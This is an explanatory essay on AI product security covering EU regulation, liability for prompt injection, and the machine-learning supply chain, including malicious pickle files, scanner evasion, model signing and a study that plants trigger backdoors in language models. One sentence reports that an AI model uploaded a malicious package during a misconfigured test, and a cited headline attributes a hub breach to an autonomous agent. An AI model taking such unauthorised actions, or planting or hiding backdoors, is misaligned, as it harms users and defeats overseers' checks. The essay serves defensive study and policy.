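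Whether the act covers an AI product depends on how people get it. A coding agent that runs on a laptop, a phone app for a chatbot and a toy with a voice assistant are all products with digital elements. If an app can't work without a model on its maker's servers, the act treats those servers as part of the product. A chatbot that people reach only through a website is usually a service outside the act, though other EU security rules may apply to its provider. People who use the same model may therefore have different protection depending on whether they use an app or a browser.

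The act's coverage of downloadable models is less certain. The act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers. The program that loads the weights is clearly software, but regulators or courts may have to decide whether weights count as software when a developer publishes them without a program. Even if they do, some downloadable models would be exempt from the act's main duties because they are open-source projects with no commercial purpose.

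The reporting duty also covers only some of the flaws researchers find. Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak before anyone had used it in an attack, so a similar report today would not trigger the 24-hour deadline. Until the other duties begin, the fix would still depend on the vendor's disclosure policy. The duty is most useful for flaws that attackers find first, because the maker must now report them.

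The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will be difficult to apply to agents. The industry already knows that language models can mistake data for instructions. Treating that weakness alone as a violation would make it illegal to sell any email agent in the EU after 2027, but ignoring it would leave the main risk of these products outside the rule. Regulators will probably apply the ban to something narrower, such as a specific route by which an outsider can make the product leak data. They could then compare the maker's choices with what CaMeL and similar designs have shown to be possible.

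### Should developers pay for the damage?

A law can also let victims sue. CISA's pledge creates no legal liability, although Help Net Security observes that the phrase "take ownership of customer security outcomes" hints at it.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to 10,000 firms, and each firm has a one-in-1,000 chance every year of losing 200,000 dollars to a prompt injection. Their expected losses total 2 million dollars a year. A safer design would cost the developer 500,000 dollars a year and halve those losses, saving its customers a million. Without liability, the developer saves nothing by adopting the design, and customers can't see the difference well enough to pay more for it. If the developer had to pay for every loss, it would spend 500,000 dollars a year to save a million.

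Varian used the same reasoning when he found that a fine should fall on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. Liability also suits AI because it doesn't require officials to choose a technique that may be out of date in a year, and it can protect people who never signed a contract with the maker, such as patients whose records a clinic's AI agent sends to a stranger.

Under current US law, the cost often falls on the company using the software rather than on its maker. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies with unreasonable security, and Mondaq notes that Californian consumers can sue businesses that fail to protect their data. In this example, the clinic is the obvious target because it held the records, even if the assistant's maker chose the unsafe default. The clinic can try to recover the money from the maker, but standard software contracts usually limit what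 a customer can claim.

The EU has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the maker was careless, and a lack of security updates can make a product defective. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or losses to businesses, so the 10,000 firms could not use it to claim for losses from prompt injections.

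Opponents of liability also have good arguments. Nobody can eliminate prompt injection, so a maker that had to pay for every successful attack might withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. It is also hard to prove that an agent caused a loss. If only one firm in four could do so, the safer design would cost the maker 500,000 dollars and save it only 250,000, so it would keep the old design. When a model, an application and a customer's settings all contributed to a leak, most of the money might go to lawyers and experts. Large developers can insure themselves against such cases more easily than start-ups can, and volunteer maintainers, who can't insure themselves at all, would need an exemption.

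Liability could also damage the relationship between vendors and researchers. A researcher's report proves that the vendor knew about a flaw, and a CVE record gives every customer's lawyer a starting point for a claim. A company that expects to be sued may choose not to invite reports, or ask researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Customers would then know less about their risks than they do under the voluntary system.

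Most of these problems come from making developers pay for every successful attack, and a rule based on their conduct would avoid many of them. A court could ask whether the agent needed the permission it misused, whether the developer left a dangerous setting on, whether it kept logs, and whether a practical design such as CaMeL's would have prevented the loss. Whether a clever attacker eventually got through would matter less. The court could also treat a developer's record with researchers as evidence of care. A developer that invited reports and fixed flaws promptly should be in a stronger position than one that ignored a clear warning, and one that discouraged reports should not be able to argue that it didn't know about a flaw.

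## Securing the machine-learning supply chain

Designs such as CaMeL restrict what an agent can do with the text it reads, but they depend on the model and the software around it being sound. Somebody may have tampered with either before the agent's maker installed it. Developers assemble AI products from training data, pretrained weights, code libraries, model hubs and outside services, which together form the machine-learning supply chain. A flaw in one part can spread to thousands of products whose makers did not cause it.

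### One assistant and its parts

Suppose an insurance company builds an assistant that reads accident reports and drafts replies to customers. Its engineers use Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models, to download a base model, a general-purpose model trained by another company. They then fine-tune it (train it further) on 5,000 old claims. They run it with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and several dozen smaller libraries. The assistant can look up policies and send email.

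| Part | What somebody could alter | Who could notice | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tools | The email tool, so that it also sends copies to a stranger | The insurer, if it keeps logs | The tool's maker; the insurer can disconnect it at once |
| Fine-tuned weights | The file on the insurer's server, or some of the 5,000 claims | The insurer, if it recorded what the originals looked like | The insurer |
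| Base model | The weights, before or after publication | The developer; users too, if they can check the file against a signature | The developer |
| Training data | Web pages that the developer later collects | The developer, and almost nobody else | The developer, by retraining |
| Libraries | A new release, through a maintainer's stolen account | Maintainers, the registry that distributes the library, and companies that scan packages | Maintainers |
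| Model hub | The files it stores, or the page that describes them | The hub, and anyone with an independent record of the files | The hub |

Repairs take longer to reach users than they did in the React case, where site owners only had to install a new version. If the base model's developer publishes repaired weights, the insurer can't simply swap them in, because it fine-tuned the old ones. It has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new weights.

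### Files that run code

Pickle, Python's usual way of saving an object, is one of the file formats that can hold code as well as weights. A pickle file contains a program that rebuilds the object when somebody loads the file. That program can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. An attacker can therefore publish a model that works normally but steals passwords while it loads.

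A safetensors file can't do this. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), it contains a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so the loading software has no instructions to carry out. This makes the file safe to open, but the format doesn't affect how the model behaves, and a model trained to give bad advice will do so in either format.

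*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the safer format had spread among Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9 per cent of the 16,661 repositories still contained pickle files, and those with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. Developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a user may still load the old file. The share of repositories with pickle files may have changed since, as Hugging Face now describes safetensors as its hub's default format and is working with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch.

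PyTorch has a restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6, which opens pickle files but allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4 per cent) contained a model the loader would block. Some libraries switch it off so that their models will open. The team's loader, PickleBall, uses a library's source code to work out which functions its genuine models need, and blocks the rest. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious files and opened 79.8 per cent of 252 harmless ones. A company could reasonably accept being unable to open about a fifth of harmless models from strangers, but a library's maintainers would hear complaints from users.

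A repository can also include ordinary Python code that the model needs to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. The study counted partly by file name, so some of these models may load without the code. The repositories include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. When users switch on an option to trust the code, it runs with the same access to their computer as any other program. Safetensors does not protect against this, because the code is in a separate file from the weights. Four common model scanners reported nothing in the code that would run on loading, mainly because they examine saved weights and not the programs stored with them.

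### What scanners catch

Malicious models are rare. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a three-month search of the Chinese company Ant Group's internal copy of Hugging Face, which found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that the search covered about 760,000 models, so about one in 8,000 was malicious. It also cites a search of 12,793 models that found 14 malicious ones, or about one in 900. The rate depends on which models researchers choose and how well their detector works, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole hub. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) found more cases on the hub, some of which gave an outsider remote control of the computer, and the researchers informed Hugging Face.

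Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's models, had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Most of these issues probably come from harmless models that use functions an attacker might also use.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) introduces ModelShield, a scanner that monitors what a model does while it runs, and compares it with other scanners on the 336 files that Kellas and colleagues had collected.

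| Scanner | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 |
| DynaHug | 0 | 252 |

Fickling failed mostly because it could not read PyTorch's file format, and DynaHug failed mostly because its makers had trained it on a narrower range of models. According to the paper, one of the 84 files is mislabelled, so some counts of misses may be one too high.

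Malicious files are so rare that most of PickleScan's warnings would be false, despite its high detection rate. If a hub holds a million files and one in 8,000 is malicious, then at the rates in the table PickleScan would catch about 118 of the 125 malicious files and flag about 63,500 harmless ones. Only about one warning in 540 would be real, and users who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore them. The harmless files in the test may be harder to judge than typical ones, in which case a larger share of warnings would be real.

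A scanner can also fail by giving no verdict. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested ModelScan on 135 groups of files. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 of them, though every verdict was correct. It cleared 45 of the 65 harmless groups, so it must have caught 22 of the 70 malicious ones and reached no conclusion on the other 48. If a hub displays "no problem found" when a scan did not finish, users will assume those 48 groups are safe.

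Attackers can also design a file to get past the scanners. In a systematic search for gaps, *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) identified 22 ways in which five common libraries can open a pickle file, and the four scanners tested missed 19 of them. Pradhan and colleagues later reported a method that also got past PyTorch's restricted loader. Most scanners work from lists of forbidden or permitted functions, so an attacker can keep looking for something the lists omit. Scanning is still worthwhile because it catches careless attackers with little effort, but a format that can't hold instructions removes this problem.

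### Signing and verifying a model

A digital signature lets users check where a file came from. It relies on a pair of keys. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the result. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, published a standard format for models in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how to use it with Sigstore, a free signing service. If the developer of the insurer's base model used both, the process would go as follows:

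1. **The developer lists the files.** Its software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings. This fixes exactly what the release contains, since changing even one number in the weights would change the hash.
2. **The developer proves its identity.** It logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate shows which account asked for it, but not who was at the keyboard.
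3. **The developer signs the list.** The signature shows that whoever controlled the account approved these files together. Nobody can later replace one of them without breaking the match.
4. **Sigstore records the signature in a public log.** If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can see the entry, provided that somebody is watching the log.
5. **The insurer downloads the model and verifies it.** It computes the hashes again, checks the signature and the log entry, and states which identity it expected. A match means that this account signed these files and that nobody has changed them since.

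The insurer has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the download page. A criminal can open an account with a similar name and sign a malicious model with it, and the signature will be valid. Verification will also succeed if someone has poisoned the training data, because the developer will have signed the damaged model in good faith.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the base model's signature no longer matches. The insurer should sign the fine-tuned model and record the base model's hash. Otherwise, an employee who finds the file two years later can't tell which base model it came from or whether a warning about that model applies.

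Customers of a hosted model can't do any of this, because they never receive the files. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular version of a model. Customers have to trust the provider about which model they are using.

### What an AI bill of materials can tell you

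An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product. It is most useful after something goes wrong. If a base model turns out to be malicious, a company with 200 AI products can search its lists in minutes to find the affected products, instead of asking 200 teams. However, the list can't show whether a model is malicious.

An AI bill of materials can also be incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an open-source tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool gave them an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100. All of them had the required identifying fields, but 73 per cent gave a licence, 39 per cent (38,542) named any dataset, and only 211 had a meaningful description of the model.

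The tool itself may have caused some of these gaps. Almost every model got the same score for one group of fields, which suggests that the tool could not fill them in regardless of what the developer had written. The score also measures whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true. A developer could name one public dataset, omit ten private ones and score higher than an honest developer who left the field blank.

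A signature on the list would show who made these claims and that nobody had edited them since. Outsiders could then hold the developer to those claims, but would still need access to the training data to check whether the list was complete.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison training data by adding or altering documents so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's text contains a particular trigger. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that could mean more than 100,000 documents.

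Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the larger ones trained on more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

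The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The team measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of 50 points after the trigger as a working backdoor. In the poisoned models, perplexity rose by more than 200 points.

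The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. This matters to companies that hire contractors to write training examples, because one dishonest contractor might be able to supply enough poisoned ones.

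The result is easy to exaggerate. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The study is a good reason not to treat a large dataset as protection in itself, but it doesn't show that anyone has backdoored a commercial model this way.

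Testing a finished model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is three words in a certain order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Trying a phrase similar to the trigger doesn't necessarily help either, since the German backdoor usually didn't activate when Souly and colleagues did this. The developer has a better chance of finding a backdoor, because it can search its training data for odd phrases that keep appearing next to strange text.

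### Stolen accounts and package registries

The insurer's libraries come from package registries, which are public collections of code such as PyPI. Anyone can publish there, largely without review, which let Anthropic's Mythos 5 upload a malicious package during a misconfigured test. Users normally protect themselves by choosing well-known packages, but this fails if an attacker takes over the account that publishes one.

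The Atlantic Council describes two large supply-chain attacks, Shai-Hulud in September 2025 and Miasma in June 2026. Both used self-spreading malicious packages and targeted maintainers' accounts and release systems rather than flaws in the code. Recent incidents have affected tens of thousands of open-source repositories, according to Palo Alto Networks. Finding every vulnerability in these packages would not have prevented the attacks, because the malicious code arrived later as an update.

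The April 2026 attack that affected one of OpenAI's developer tools came through Axios, a JavaScript library. It could have let the attackers make malware look genuine by signing it with the certificate that Macs use to recognise OpenAI's software. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce this risk because a thief has only minutes to use one, but a thief who controls the developer's account can request another.

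Registry attacks also complicate the usual advice to install updates quickly, because a company that installs every new version within the hour gets malicious releases as early as security fixes. Waiting a few days to install routine updates gives others time to notice a malicious release, but companies should immediately install fixes for flaws that attackers already exploit. The delay protects a company only if somebody else installs or examines the release in the meantime.

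### Reliance on one hub

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It verified that its published software packages were clean and advised users to replace their access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such findings cover only the systems and logs the company examined.

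On this evidence, people who downloaded models were not harmed. But Hugging Face serves about 13 million users, and it stores the models and runs the scans that help users decide whether to trust them. An intruder with full control of a hub could replace a file and display a clean scan result beside it. If the hub verified signatures on users' behalf, the intruder could fake that result too.

The insurer can protect itself by verifying the signature on its own computers, against an identity obtained directly from the developer. A thief with the developer's hub token might be able to upload a new file in the developer's name, but could not sign it without also controlling the separate account used for signing. The insurer should also keep a copy of the exact version it uses, so it can keep working if the hub goes offline. But a private copy can still contain malicious files. The 91 malicious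 models in the 2024 search were on Ant Group's private copy of Hugging Face.

### What outside researchers can and cannot check

Much of the evidence on model files comes from people who don't work for a hub. Kellas and colleagues released their 336 files, which let others compare scanners on equal terms. Liu and colleagues told the affected vendors about the gaps they found, and received acknowledgements from NVIDIA and others and a $6,000 bounty from Protect AI. That was a modest sum for six authors whose findings were useful to everyone who relies on these scanners.

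Hugging Face has also let outside researchers test its defences. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in two machine-learning libraries. The researchers wanted to know whether the hub's scanners would recognise working exploits of these flaws. They asked for permission before uploading any malicious files, and Hugging Face agreed. Hubs should publish a standing permission of this kind and provide a private area for test files, so that researchers without contacts at a hub can do the same work.

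Researchers can study file formats and public code because they can get copies, but they usually can't get training data or the weights of hosted models. When a model can be downloaded, they can read its weights, but nobody has a dependable way to recognise a backdoor among billions of them. The poisoning experiment was possible because the researchers trained the models themselves and knew what they had added. Few independent researchers could afford to repeat it at that scale.

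Developers have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, such as protecting personal information and trade secrets. Some also face copyright lawsuits and may not want a record of what they used. They could still let an outside examiner search the data on site under a confidentiality agreement. The examiner would publish the method and results but not the data itself. The agreement should not let the developer block unfavourable results, for the same reason that Transluce refuses to give developers a veto.

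### Commitments and who pays for them

Neither CISA's pledge nor the Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers model weights, so much of what follows would have to be voluntary or written into contracts. CISA and its partners have published guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others, which could be a starting point for such contracts.

| Who | Commitment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Publish weights in safetensors, withdraw old pickle copies and sign every release | A few days of engineering; some users must update old software |
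| Developers | Keep a dated record of training sources and let an outside examiner search the data | Storage, staff time and legal risk |
| Hubs | Show unfinished scans as unfinished, and require users to opt in before they download files that can run code | Complaints from users and publishers |
| Hubs | Warn everyone who downloaded a file that later proves malicious | Records of downloads, which raise privacy concerns |
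| Deployers | Verify signatures themselves, keep a copy of the exact version and list every component | Staff time for each product |
| Deployers | Load new models first on a machine with no passwords or internet access | A separate test machine and a slower release |

The commitments on formats and signatures should come first. They are inexpensive, outsiders can check whether a company keeps them, and one developer's work protects everyone who downloads the model. Examining training data costs more and gives less certainty, so it makes most sense for base models that thousands of products rely on.

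Hubs will be reluctant to put obstacles in front of popular models. But a hub can convert a pickle file once, while its users would together have to do it thousands of times. It can also spread the cost among the companies that depend on it and pay for its services.

Deployers' costs are the hardest to share, because each company has to check its own products. Small firms often can't, so the company that sells them an AI product should do the checks and tell its customers about any component that later proves unsafe. The seller chose the components and can divide the cost among all its customers.

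### What to ask of volunteers

None of these commitments should fall on volunteer maintainers by default, because volunteers can face complaints when a safeguard blocks their models, as well as false warnings from security scanners. For example, the text-analysis library flair switches off PyTorch's restricted loader because its models need functions that the loader doesn't allow. Kellas and colleagues found that maintainers do this for convenience and because users press them to keep models working. One of flair's models, with more than a million downloads, also carries a scanner's warning on Hugging Face, although the researchers read through its code and found it harmless.

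It is fair to ask maintainers to use two-factor authentication, because a stolen account endangers all their users and it takes little time. Asking them to sign releases is also reasonable if the registry or hub makes signing automatic. Rewriting a library to use safetensors is a much bigger request. A company that wants this done should write the change, test it on old models and help with the problems users report afterwards, or pay the maintainer to do so. The grants for handling vulnerability reports may not cover this work.

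Deployers can also check a project's health before relying on it. The Atlantic Council recommends OpenSSF's Scorecard, a tool that checks, among other things, whether a project signs its releases and whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation. A volunteer working alone can't pass the second check, however good the code is. A company that still wants to use a low-scoring library could lend the project an engineer for a few hours a week. The engineer would share the volunteer's work, and the company would learn of a stolen account much sooner.
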